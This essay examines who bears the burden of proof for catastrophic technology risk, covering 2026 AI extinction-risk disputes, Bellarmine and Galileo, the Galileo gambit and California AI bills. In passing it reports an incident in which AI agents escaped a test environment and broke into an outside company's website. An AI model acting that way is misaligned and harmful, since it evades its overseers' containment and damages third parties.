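# Who must show evidence when a new technology may be catastrophic: the burden of proof, the Galileo comparison and AI risk

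## What a burden of proof is

The burden of proof is the duty to give reasons or evidence for a claim, and the side that carries it loses the dispute if neither side shows anything. Courts have detailed rules about who carries it, and people apply a looser version of those rules in ordinary arguments. The rules are hard to apply when someone warns that a new technology could cause a catastrophe that has never happened. The person giving the warning has no past disaster to cite, and the technology is too new for its developers to have a long safety record. The outcome then depends largely on which side has to give reasons or evidence first. Artificial intelligence is the main current case, but people had much the same argument about leaded petrol, the ozone layer and the first nuclear test.

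### The exchange of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and explained why in a thread on X. He had spent three years at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said both were racing to build superintelligence (AI that outdoes people at nearly everything) and "gambling with our lives", while the people building it sincerely believed that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving the models.

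A day later Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend) at Anthropic, publicly backed him. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Hubinger also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Coxon's post had more than 150 million views by 10 September, according to Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*.

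Three critics then asked for proof. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, objected that Coxon's confidence relied on "completely speculative technology that doesn't exist", and advised readers to ask anyone who predicts extinction how it would happen. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, was gentler with Coxon and accepted him as a witness to what people at the two companies think, but had never seen a sophisticated explanation of how a superintelligent machine with a motive would manage to kill every human. Cantrill (2026), an engineer who builds computers, quoted Carl Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence in *The contagion of fear*. Cantrill argued that no technologist could make a more extraordinary claim than this one, so the evidence should match it, and the burden lies with those making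 the claim.

Coxon had used the word "extraordinary" to put the burden on the companies. He wrote that trying to solve alignment at racing speed "should require extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". In his view, the companies were making the extraordinary claim that they should be allowed to go ahead, so each side was telling the other to prove its point.

How one reads Hubinger's post depends on who one thinks owes the evidence. If it is the person who warns, the post gives an unsupported number. If it is the builder, then Hubinger, who is in charge of the work, admits in the post that the builder cannot yet supply that evidence.

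When the evidence is too thin to settle a question, whoever carries the burden of proof loses. A finding that Hamiel quotes illustrates this. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, worked through scenarios in which AI might cause extinction. They could not show in any of them that AI would definitely threaten humanity's existence, and they "could not rule out the possibility". Hamiel reads this as a failure to make the case, with a caveat attached because nobody ever rules out destruction. He is right that the caveat would be true of almost anything. But a developer who had to show that AI was safe could not have done it with that report either.

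### Burden, standard and default

A criminal trial distinguishes the burden of proof, the standard of proof and the default, which the September argument conflated. The prosecution has the burden of proof, so if it presents no evidence, the defendant goes free without having to present any. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden, and in a criminal court it must leave no reasonable doubt. The default is what people believe or do until someone meets the burden. In a trial, the default is to treat the defendant as innocent.

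Each of these can change independently. Someone who sues for damages also carries the burden, but need only show that the claim is more likely true than not. A legislature can also reverse the default. In most countries, for example, a company may not sell a new medicine until it has satisfied a regulator that the medicine works and is acceptably safe. Sagan's maxim concerns the standard and gives no guidance about the default, which in this case is what should happen to AI development while people wait for the extraordinary evidence.

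Lawyers also split the burden into a duty to produce some evidence and a duty to persuade. The two can fall on opposite sides, as they do for self-defence in England and most American states. The defendant has the lighter duty of producing some evidence of self-defence, perhaps a bruise or their own account, before the jury considers it. The prosecution then has the heavier duty of persuading the jury beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant was not acting in self-defence.

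Much of the criticism of Coxon concerned the burden of production. Forlini complained that he offered no screenshots, emails or examples of leaders disregarding a warning sign. The journalist Taylor Lorenz, whom Forlini quotes, wanted "actual proof and receipts" of negligence. It is fair to ask for such evidence from someone who accuses two companies of behaving badly, and Coxon had not provided it. But evidence of carelessness would not settle much about extinction, because a careless company may be building something harmless.

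Coxon did offer some evidence about extinction itself, by testifying that colleagues fear it in private, and Hubinger then confirmed this under his own name. The weight of this testimony depends on whether such people are in a position to know. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, was dismayed that so few reporters asked whether they are, assuming instead that the people who make a technology must know best. Ball also reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable". That is some support, but like the earlier testimony, it is an expert's judgement.

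Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that sceptics have seen such warnings as part of an effort to make AI products seem all-powerful. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he left, so he had little to gain. Hubinger still works there and a stock market flotation is approaching, so he may have a financial motive, although "we have no plan" would be an unlikely way to promote the company.

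Forlini saw one merit in Coxon's vagueness, which is that it might make it easier to speak for other insiders who would not want to bear the burden of proof. Putting a heavy burden on whoever warns has the drawback that people with only partial evidence keep quiet, so nobody combines it into a full case.

### Believing a danger and guarding against it

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 15% thinks it will probably not happen, but would still refuse to board an aircraft with a 15% chance of crashing. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) made this comparison, noting that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. The burden of proof for acting on a claim is therefore separate from the burden for believing it, and evidence far too weak to justify belief may be plenty to justify action.

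Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, describes a decision of this sort. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal and was leaving mathematical research for AI safety, asked Gowers, a fellow mathematician, to join the scientific advisory panel of a Mathematical AI Safety Institute he was setting up. Gowers agreed, though he was less concerned than Tsimerman. He did not know how worried he should be, and because the stakes were so high, he wanted as many people as possible to think seriously about the question. He estimated that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

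Joining a panel takes little effort. This reasoning does not commit Gowers to a ban on improving AI models, which would be far more disruptive, and a person could sensibly want far better evidence for the ban than for the panel. Even someone who doubts the danger more than Gowers does can want to guard against it. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) argues that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, but still sees "tremendous value" in political and industry cooperation on AI safety.

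By Coxon's account, people at Anthropic fully understand the stakes but keep building because they believe no one else will act responsibly.

People can also suspend judgement for years about what to believe, but they can't put off action in the same way. While they argue, the companies either train the next model or they don't, so somebody's preferred outcome is in force the whole time. For questions of belief, we could almost do without the phrase "burden of proof". Each side could state its prior probability, meaning how likely it judges the claim to be before considering the specific evidence, and they could argue about that. This would often be more honest, because someone who says "the burden is on you" tends to be giving the claim a low prior without stating or defending it. The phrase is harder to give up for questions of action, because there is always a default and somebody always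 has to argue against it.

### Two ways of being wrong

Any default, and any standard of proof, will produce some false alarms, where people act against a danger that was not real, and some missed warnings, where they fail to act against one that was.

Cantrill's essay opens with a false alarm that he helped to cause. In his first year at university, the week before finals, he and some friends told a packed computer lab, as a prank, that a virus was spreading and everyone had to eject their floppy disks. People screamed, switched off machines, pulled out cables and lost work. When the pranksters owned up, some students refused to believe them. If there had really been a virus and the students had kept typing, that would have been a missed warning, and they might have lost the work anyway.

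The story shows what Cantrill fears from the extinction warnings, which is that alarm spreads faster than evidence and is hard to reverse. Lorenz has a related worry that vague alarm leads to "terrible policy". The story is an imperfect guide to AI because the pranksters knew there was no virus, whereas Hubinger appears to mean what he says. One of the two errors can also do far more harm than the other, and that difference can be turned into a formula for how much evidence to demand.

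### Why a new technology makes this hard

Most of the evidence about an old technology comes from its past. Engineers know something about how bridges collapse because some have collapsed. By contrast, *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) points out that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no established field has a record of predicting one. A figure like 10% sounds like an expert estimate when it comes from someone with "alignment science" in his job title, but expert estimates of this kind do not yet exist. Gold is right, but the point also applies to low figures, since a critic who puts the chance at one in a million has no track record either.

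The remaining evidence is partial. Hamiel holds that there is no evidence today for recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI builds better AI, which builds better AI again. That is too categorical, since Axios reported the same month that the leading systems had made large gains within a year in autonomy, hacking and the ability to speed up AI research. Coxon cited the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into an outside company's website. People disagree about whether the gains or the attack are steps towards extinction.

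The default also favours whoever moves first. Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK (2026), noted that in September 2026 no federal law in the United States regulated AI models. A company that wants to train a stronger model can therefore do so, and anyone who objects has to argue against something that already exists and has customers. This arrangement arose because the technology arrived before the rules, not because anyone weighed false alarms against missed warnings.

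It also puts any company that stops alone at a disadvantage. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to halt development if it failed to control its models' risks, arguing, as RTHK reports, that a lone pause would let less cautious rivals dominate the industry. OpenAI did halt training of its latest models for two weeks that August. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would reverse the default. His office says it would immediately pause the development of increasingly powerful AI and ban any system that humanity cannot fully control. Under such a law, developers would have to wait while the argument was unresolved, and they would have to look for the evidence.

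### Four positions

Most answers to who owes evidence fall near one of four positions, and some people hold more than one. The evidence-first view is that costly restrictions must wait for strong evidence of harm. The precautionary view is that lack of certainty is no reason to delay protection, and its strong form requires developers to show safety. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, took the strong form when it recommended that developers of the most advanced AI systems carry the burden of proving them suitable for release. The expected-loss view is that the evidence required should fall as the possible harm grows, which is close to how Gowers reasoned about the panel. The evidence-gathering view is that ignorance justifies rules designed to produce evidence. MacKenzie, in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, describes an American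 bill with that aim. Under the bill, developers would submit advanced systems for testing before deployment, and the Department of Energy would generate data to guide later rules.

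## The comparison with Galileo

People who argue over who must provide evidence often bring up the Italian astronomer Galileo Galilei. The Roman Inquisition, a court of the Catholic Church, tried him in 1633 for defending Nicolaus Copernicus's theory that the earth moves around the sun, after the Church had condemned it as contrary to the Bible. Galileo was right that the earth moves, so people on every side of a dispute about a new technology would like to compare themselves to him.

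### Three uses of the comparison

Some people cast whoever gives the warning as Galileo and the authorities who dismiss it as the Church. Others cast the innovator as Galileo and those who urge caution as the Inquisition. When people who warn of catastrophe claim Galileo as a forerunner, sceptics reply that Galileo had evidence.

There are few documented examples about AI, and the clearest one compares the innovator to Galileo. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal papal letter) about AI. David Orban, a futurist who has argued for AI rights and human enhancement, replied that Rome risked "a second Galileo". In *Where the Pope is right about AI*, he hoped that the Church would see its error about transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond human limits, sooner than it saw its error about Galileo. He put that earlier delay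 at 500 years, but it was closer to 360, since Pope John Paul II acknowledged the error in 1992.

Orban agrees with the pope about the danger of AI monopolies and about protecting people who decline to enhance themselves. He objects to the encyclical's statement that "humanity must never be replaced or surpassed", not to safety rules. That statement is largely a judgement about what is good, so observations like Galileo's could not show that Orban is right about it. From the New World's *The Enemies of Progress* is closer to a dispute about safety, but the technology is nuclear power. The essay's list of people who held society back includes both the "zealots who arrested and censored Galileo" and the protesters it blames for the creation of America's nuclear regulator.

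Outright claims to be Galileo are harder to find among people who warn about AI than among people who reject mainstream climate science. In Scientific American, the astrophysicist Mario Livio called the second group's use of Galileo "a logical fallacy".

The sceptic's retort also tends to appear in pieces. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) answer critics who say that their AI company, Mechanize, will help destroy the world. They object that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, should be full of evidence, given its title, and is not. This is half of the retort. The other half is the historical claim that Galileo did have evidence, but the history reflects less well on everyone than the retort suggests.

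### Bellarmine's terms and Galileo's

Copernicus published his theory in 1543. By 1615 it had two rivals. In the ancient system of Ptolemy, the sun and planets all circle a motionless earth. In the newer system of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, the planets circle the sun while the sun circles a motionless earth. In 1615 Paolo Antonio Foscarini, a Carmelite friar, published a book arguing that Copernicus was right and that his theory was compatible with the Bible. Foscarini then wrote to Cardinal Robert Bellarmine, a leading theologian and an adviser to the Inquisition.

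Bellarmine answered on 12 April 1615 in the *Letter to Paolo A. Foscarini, on Galileo’s Claim in favor of Heliocentrism*. He had no objection to astronomers supposing that the earth moves, if that helped them predict where the planets would appear. But he called it "a very dangerous thing" to assert that the earth really moves, because this would anger philosophers and theologians and harm the faith by making the Bible false. If there were a true demonstration, he wrote, the Church would have to admit that it had misunderstood the Bible. He would not believe one existed "until it is shown me", and "in case of doubt" one must not abandon the traditional reading.

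Bellarmine put the burden of proof on the Copernicans. The standard of proof was demonstration, which in the philosophy of the time meant showing that the observed effects could have no other cause. Without a demonstration, the default was the Church Fathers' reading of the Bible. Together, these rules meant that a theory with good but incomplete support would be rejected.

Galileo's public answer was the *Letter to the Grand Duchess Christina of Tuscany*, which he wrote in 1615 to the mother of his patron. He argued that before anyone condemns a claim about nature, "those who judge it to be false" must show that it is "not rigorously demonstrated". His practical reason was that people who think an argument is wrong find its faults more easily than people who believe it, because believers only become surer when they go over it again. He gave the example of an elderly mathematician at Pisa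 who studied Copernicus to refute him and ended up defending him.

This moved the burden but did not change Bellarmine's standard or default. In the same passage Galileo conceded that if a claim contradicts the Bible and nobody has rigorously demonstrated it, people must hold it "undoubtedly false". So much of the letter depends on whether he had a demonstration, and he was vague about that. *The Notion of Scientific Proof in Galileo's Letter to Christina* points out that he at first called the theory only "well founded" on demonstrations, which could mean that they supported parts of it. Later in the letter he drops the qualification, and most readers would have thought that a proof existed.

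Galileo was franker in his notes answering Bellarmine point by point, *Galileo's Considerations on the Copernican Opinion* (1615). There he called it "very prudent" to withhold belief until someone produces a demonstration, and he offered to let the Church dismiss the Copernicans if they were "not more than ninety percent right". But he also placed a heavier burden on their opponents. Anyone who wanted to condemn the theory in court "must first demonstrate it to be physically false", whereas in the letter to Christina opponents had only to find a gap in the proof.

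The notes also compare the consequences of the two possible mistakes. By examining the astronomy first, the Church could ban the theory without risk if it turned out to be false, and avoid a scandal if it turned out to be true. A ban before the examination was safe only if the theory was false. In the terms of the modern dispute, Galileo was warning the Church against a damaging false alarm, and he could recommend patience because he thought waiting would do no harm.

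The Church did not take the advice, and a panel of the Inquisition condemned the theory in 1616. Galileo returned to the subject in his *Dialogue* of 1632, and the trial followed. The University of Navarra's account of the sentence corrects some of the legend: the court did not torture him, and it commuted his imprisonment to what became house arrest near Florence. He was 69 at the trial and remained confined until he died, but he finished his most important scientific work under house arrest and published it in 1638.

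Arcangeli, in *At the Roots of the 1616 Decree*, argues that suspending judgement was the most scientifically reasonable attitude in 1615, because none of the three systems had yet prevailed on physical evidence. This is a fair defence of doubting Copernicus but a weaker one of Bellarmine, who proposed that doubt should count for one side rather than leave the question open. The panel of 1616 then closed the question altogether.

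### What Galileo could show

An inscription near the Villa Medici in Rome states that the Inquisition held Galileo there for "having seen that the earth moves around the sun". A lecture in the Gifford Archives quotes the inscription and objects that this is the one thing he had not seen. Through his telescope he had seen moons circling Jupiter, which showed that not everything in the sky circles the earth. He had also seen the phases of Venus, which were his best evidence.

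In Ptolemy's system, Venus always stays roughly between the earth and the sun, so its lit side faces mostly away from us and we should only see a crescent. Galileo saw a thin crescent when Venus was near and a fully lit disc, with about a sixth of the crescent's diameter, when it was far away. Venus must therefore pass behind the sun, which it can do only if it circles the sun. This ruled out Ptolemy's system but not Tycho's, in which Venus also circles the sun and an observer on earth would see the same phases.

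In his notes Galileo wrote as if either Ptolemy or Copernicus had to be right, so that whatever counted against Ptolemy counted for Copernicus. The earth does either move or stand still, but Ptolemy's system was not the only one in which it stands still.

Galileo relied on the tides to show that the earth moves. He thought that the earth's daily spin and its yearly motion around the sun add together on one side of the globe and partly cancel on the other, so that every sea speeds up and slows down once a day, making its water slosh. He was wrong, because this mechanism would produce one high tide a day, whereas most coasts have two, and the main cause of the tides is the moon.

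Some of the evidence counted against Copernicus. If the earth travels around the sun, the nearer stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, just as a nearby tree shifts against distant hills as one walks past. Nobody could detect this shift, called stellar parallax. Copernicans answered that the stars were too far away. But the stars also appeared to have a measurable width, and at such distances that width implied enormous size. A star's yearly shift equals the angle that the earth's whole orbit would fill when seen from the star. If the star looks wider than the largest shift that could have escaped notice, it must be wider than the earth's orbit, which is more than 200 times the width of the sun. In Tycho's system the stars could sit just beyond Saturn and be of ordinary size.

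The widths were an illusion caused by the eye, the air and the way light spreads inside a telescope, but nobody fully understood this until the nineteenth century. So a careful astronomer in 1615 had a respectable reason to prefer Tycho's system. There were physical reasons too. The Wilson Quarterly explains that in Aristotle's physics, which most scholars accepted, things fell because the earth was at the centre. Anyone who claimed that the earth moved needed a new physics, and Galileo had only parts of one.

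Friedrich Bessel measured the parallax of a star in 1838. It was about a third of an arcsecond, or less than one ten-thousandth of a degree. The objectors of 1615 would have asked for this test, but most astronomers had accepted the earth's motion long before Bessel's measurement, because the work of Kepler and Newton explained the planets' motions in a way that Tycho's system could not, and because James Bradley had found another effect of the earth's motion on starlight in the 1720s. In the case of AI, people also dispute whether an argument can properly persuade anyone before the decisive observation arrives.

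The retort that Galileo had evidence is true, but it helps the sceptic less than it seems to. He had excellent evidence against one rival theory, mistaken evidence for his own, and no good answer to the problem of the stars. Someone who believed only what had been demonstrated would have rejected a true theory in 1615. Even under the rule in the letter to Christina, Galileo would have lost to a competent opponent. The opponent needed only to point out that Tycho's system explained Venus equally well. That would have shown a gap in the demonstration, and by Galileo's own concession the theory would then have been "undoubtedly false". Under the stricter rule in his notes, nobody could have condemned it. The evidence was the same under both rules, so the result depended on what the opponent had to prove.

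The sceptic can still fairly say that anyone with a good telescope could check Galileo's report about Venus, and that it disproved a theory most educated people believed. Someone who wants to be the Galileo of AI risk needs evidence that others can check in the same way.

### The Galileo gambit

The inference from "they dismissed me" to "I am right" is usually called the Galileo gambit. Science or Not's *Persecuted prophets and maligned mavericks* (2012) describes people who claim a place in a tradition of persecuted geniuses, and quotes Carl Sagan's reply that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, "but they also laughed at Bozo the Clown". Logically Fallacious' *Galileo Fallacy* includes a more modest version, in which ridicule should make an idea somewhat more credible without proving it. Some arithmetic shows what is wrong with this version, though it sounds more reasonable.

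Suppose that people make 1,000 novel claims, of which 50 are true. Experts dismiss 20 of the true ones and 855 of the 950 false ones. In this invented example, the experts are fairly bad at recognising true novel claims, since they reject two in five.

| | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts dismiss it | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Experts do not dismiss it | 30 | 95 | 125 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

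Each claim has a prior probability of 5%. If the experts dismiss it, the chance that it is true falls to 20 out of 875, or about 2.3%. If they do not, the chance rises to 30 out of 125, or 24%. So dismissal more than halves the probability, even though these experts dismissed 20 people who were right. Those 20 may later be honored, while hardly anyone remembers the other 855, which is probably why the gambit feels persuasive.

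The size of the fall depends on the share of true claims that experts dismiss, divided by the share of false claims they dismiss. Here they dismiss 40% of true claims and 90% of false ones, a ratio of about 0.44. Multiplying the odds that a claim is true by this ratio gives the new odds, so 1 to 19 becomes about 1 to 43. Dismissal could raise the probability only if experts dismissed a larger share of true claims than of false ones.

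Dismissal carries less information as the ratio gets closer to one. If experts reject 90% of all new claims without looking at them, they dismiss 45 of the true claims and 855 of the false ones. A dismissed claim is then true with probability 45/900, or 5%, the same as before the dismissal. Galileo accused his opponents of something like this in the letter to Christina, where he complained that they wanted to condemn Copernicus without "so much as reading" him. In his notes he offered to settle the matter by a vote in which each opponent's ballot counted for ten of his, provided every voter had studied the arguments on both sides.

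Dismissal is also weak evidence when the experts would lose money or position by agreeing, when they copy one another, or when they object to a claim's consequences rather than its truth. In much of his letter, Bellarmine objects to consequences. The strength of the evidence also depends on whether the experts found the claim false or only unproven. The RAND researchers found extinction by AI only unproven.

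Dismissal should sometimes make a claim more credible. Suppose a company ignores wild accusations about its product and mostly denies the more plausible ones. If it denied 45 of the 50 true claims and 665 of the 950 false ones, a denied claim would be true with probability 45/710, or about 6.3%, compared with 5% for all the claims. This works only if the company has some idea which claims are true. These figures are invented, and only historical evidence can show how often, if ever, this has happened with dangerous technologies.

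Galileo himself argued in the notes that one Copernican's opinion was worth more than a hundred opponents', because every Copernican had started out on the other side and nobody ever moved back. The argument has some merit, since people seldom adopt an unpopular view for no reason. But he also claimed that bad arguments never persuade anyone, and the sects that have won converts are evidence against that. Similarly, Coxon's decision to give up his Anthropic shares is much stronger evidence that he is sincere than that his forecast is right.

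It is not even clear that AI experts have dismissed the warning. Marcus and Cantrill reject it, while Hinton and Hubinger take it seriously. Neither row of the table describes a case in which the experts disagree with one another. A 2.3% chance is also far too low to justify belief, but it could be high enough to justify precautions against extinction.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Waiting for proof that the earth moves did not risk a catastrophe. Bessel measured stellar parallax more than two centuries after the letter to Foscarini. The delay harmed Galileo and the readers of banned books, but the Church's wrong theory of the planets was not itself dangerous. Coxon's warning is about the end of this decade. If he is right, waiting for a demonstration could be fatal, and Galileo's advice to examine the arguments first is safe only if the examination finishes in time.

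The danger from AI also depends on what people do about it. They can change how they build AI, or decide not to build some of it. A warning that they heed may therefore never come true, and the person who gave it may seem to have raised a false alarm. Galileo did not face this problem because, as he wrote in his notes, "if the earth de facto moves, we cannot change nature".

Another difference is that Galileo asked the authorities to leave a theory alone, whereas Coxon thinks that governments may have to stop companies from doing something. A developer who insists that anyone who wants a ban must first prove the harm is following Galileo's rule closely, while a sceptic who will not believe in the danger until someone demonstrates it is following Bellarmine's. The same person can consistently hold both positions, since the first concerns action and the second belief, but cannot then claim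 to be simply on Galileo's side. Those who warn of the danger also resemble both men, because they make a startling claim about the world, as Galileo did, and want restrictions to prevent a harm that nobody has yet observed, as Bellarmine did.

It is also unclear who corresponds to the Inquisition. Winfield reports in *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not ‘fake news’* that President Trump has called fears of AI going rogue a "hoax", which makes those who warn of the danger dissenters against the most powerful government in the world. But she also reports that Anthropic and several other AI giants have called for a slowdown. A small company whose product fell under a safety ban could say with some justification that both the state and its largest competitors were against it. Orban, unlike Galileo, published his attack on the encyclical without having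 to fear a trial.

Winfield reports that in September 2026 the pope told journalists that people should take the experts' concerns about AI seriously and that "we can't just sit back". On 30 October the Vatican hosted two prominent scientists who warn about AI, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI* quotes Russell as saying that developers admit "there's a good chance that every human being will die" if they succeed.

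Even so, the Church is only a partial ally of those who warn. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* finds the encyclical's language softer than that of a Vatican document from January 2025, which discussed catastrophic risk and artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities). It also complains that the pope does not engage with the companies' view that they are developing a new species. Orban, who wants such minds to exist, likewise thinks the pope underestimates what AI could become.

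## The view that restrictions must wait for evidence

The evidence-first view applies Galileo's rule to technology, so whoever wants a restriction must first show the harm. Nearly all defenders of this view allow exceptions, and they disagree about how much evidence is enough and what a government may do in the meantime.

### The argument

One premise is that restrictions do harm from the day they begin. In the 1990s the American government limited exports of encryption software, proposed giving itself a back door into private communications, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan retell this history and point out that encryption later made online banking and shopping possible. If the restrictions had lasted, much of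 the harm would have been hard to measure, because it would have consisted of services that nobody built.

The second premise is that there is no limit to the harms people can imagine. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor ask how readers would respond if the two of them announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years. Readers would want to see the evidence. A government that restricted a technology whenever someone described a disaster would end up restricting every technology, so it needs some way to decide which descriptions to act on. One way is to look for observed harm, which is hard to fake.

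The third premise concerns legitimacy. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Officials must be able to explain a restriction to the people who lose by it, especially when the losses are large and fall unevenly. Their example is a ban on open models, AI systems that anyone can download and modify. A government would have to persuade the companies and researchers who rely on these models to give them up because of a speculative future risk. On this argument, even a correct forecast gives the state no authority to act if nobody can justify it to the public.

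These premises imply that whoever proposes a restriction carries the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor call this burden "asymmetric". They list reasons why forecasts of extinction might be too high, but not reasons why they might be too low, because the people calling for restrictions rely on high forecasts. This is a reasonable way to cross-examine an advocate but a poor way to estimate the danger, since anyone who looks only for reasons a forecast is too high will tend to end up with an estimate that is too low.

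The legitimacy premise can also be applied to AI companies. Reasonable people can reject the belief that advanced AI is safe, and a company that acts on that belief exposes them to the consequences without asking them. A defender can answer that a state has to justify what it forbids, not everything it allows. This answer works well for a risky sport, where the people in danger chose to take part, but less well for a risk that falls on everybody. A reader who commented on the essay raised a different problem. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but it is unclear how they know this if nobody can estimate that risk.

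Even if all three premises are true, they establish only who carries the burden of proof, not the standard of proof, on which holders of the view differ most.

### How much evidence, and of what

The view's best-known slogan comes from *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), a book by Adam Thierer, a policy analyst now at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He argued that people should be free to experiment with a new technology unless someone makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm. He thought society could deal with most problems as they appear. His main worry was that governments would prevent the best outcomes by planning around the worst ones.

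The philosopher Max More had proposed a similar rule in 2004, the proactionary principle, as an answer to the precautionary principle. More also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a restriction, and insists on counting the opportunities the restriction would destroy. But he wants protective measures to be proportionate to the probability and size of the harm. A small chance of an enormous harm could therefore justify a restriction before anyone had observed the harm, so the principle leaves more room for acting on warnings of catastrophe than its name suggests.

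Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), has a stricter test. In *The Greatest Technological Risks in the AI Era*, a statement to a Senate forum, Casado (2023) complained that people who predict the end of humanity often offer "minimal or no data". A year later, in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024) argued that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand the marginal risks of AI compared with existing computer systems. He cited two false alarms. Many people had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet far more powerful models had since been in use for years with little effect on security. Many had also feared that deepfakes would swing the 2024 presidential election, which had not happened. Casado has money at stake, and he acknowledged his bias at an event that Fortune (2024)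 covered, saying, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?"

Marginal risk is the danger a technology adds beyond what existing tools already allow. Suppose 2 in every 1,000 people who try to carry out some attack succeed with a search engine, and 3 in 1,000 succeed with an AI model. The model's marginal risk is 1 in 1,000, because two of the three successes would have happened anyway. Measuring marginal risk is an improvement on the common practice of showing only that a model will answer a dangerous question.

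The result depends heavily on the baseline, though. Suppose ten models come out, and each raises the success rate by 0.5 in 1,000 over the one before. Every release looks nearly harmless if regulators compare it with its predecessor, but by the tenth model the rate has risen from 2 in 1,000 with a search engine to 7 in 1,000. Casado's baseline of "existing computer systems" is ambiguous because existing systems now include powerful AI. He also defines marginal risk more narrowly than most, as a new class of risk that calls for a fundamental shift in policy. A model that made ordinary fraud ten times as common would add risk in the usual sense but might not meet his definition.

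The false alarms Casado cites are fair evidence against the particular people who raised them. Later events have weakened his conclusion that AI "appears to be tremendously safe". The Hugging Face attack of 2026 fell far short of a catastrophe, but it was an observed harm of a kind that a search engine could not have caused.

### The veto of SB 1047

These differences mattered in California in 2024, when the legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm, under the supervision of a new state board.

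Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, objected to the bill in a letter to its author, Senator Scott Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She supported rules against "demonstrable" risks such as misinformation and discrimination, but saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties, citing a paper by Kapoor and others on open models. Kapoor and others had concluded that the research was insufficient to measure the marginal risk, not that the risk was small.

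Her other objections did not depend on whether the danger was real. The bill tied companies' legal duties to official guidance that nobody had yet written, and developers had no standard tests for whether a model could cause a "critical harm". She also expected that developers would stop releasing open models if they were liable for what strangers did with them, and that some might leave the state. Lofgren called this last fear "not entirely speculative", because Meta had recently kept some of its models out of Europe. That example is some evidence, but the harms she described were still mostly forecasts. Anyone who requires evidence of danger before restricting a technology should, to be consistent, also examine the evidence for these forecasts.

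On 24 September seventeen academics published a more careful version of the position. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They asked for much less evidence before governments took lighter measures. They wanted more research on the marginal risk of AI compared with existing technologies such as search engines, and they thought that requiring developers of advanced models to disclose more would help. They also proposed a blueprint that would match possible future findings, such as a model showing a specific dangerous capability, to policy responses. People could agree on these responses even if they disagreed about whether the findings would ever come.

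Five days later Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) wrote that regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science", a phrase that opponents of AI regulation have liked since. But he also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that the bill covered models according to their size and cost, although smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and took no account of whether a model was used for something risky. Newsom was asking for better evidence about where AI was heading, which is a lower standard than proof of harm. In a statement on the California State Senate website, Wiener rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis and pointed out that the companies themselves acknowledged the risks.

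A year later Newsom signed a different bill by Wiener, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, requires the state to have a channel for reporting critical safety incidents, and gives legal protection to employees who disclose serious dangers (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). The law followed a report that Newsom had requested after the veto, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which counts prediction, modelling, simulations and adversarial testing as evidence, alongside "observed harms".

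Newsom's position changed, though perhaps not by much. He had never insisted on waiting for harm, and SB 53 mainly requires developers to disclose what they do rather than to stop doing it. The more important change was in what counted as evidence. If a simulation counts, someone who warns of an unprecedented danger has a way to meet the burden of proof.

Bommasani and most of his co-authors moved in the same direction. By July 2025 they were urging governments to adopt policies that produce evidence faster, such as encouraging tests before release and protecting outside researchers from legal threats. They also acknowledged that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries had used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

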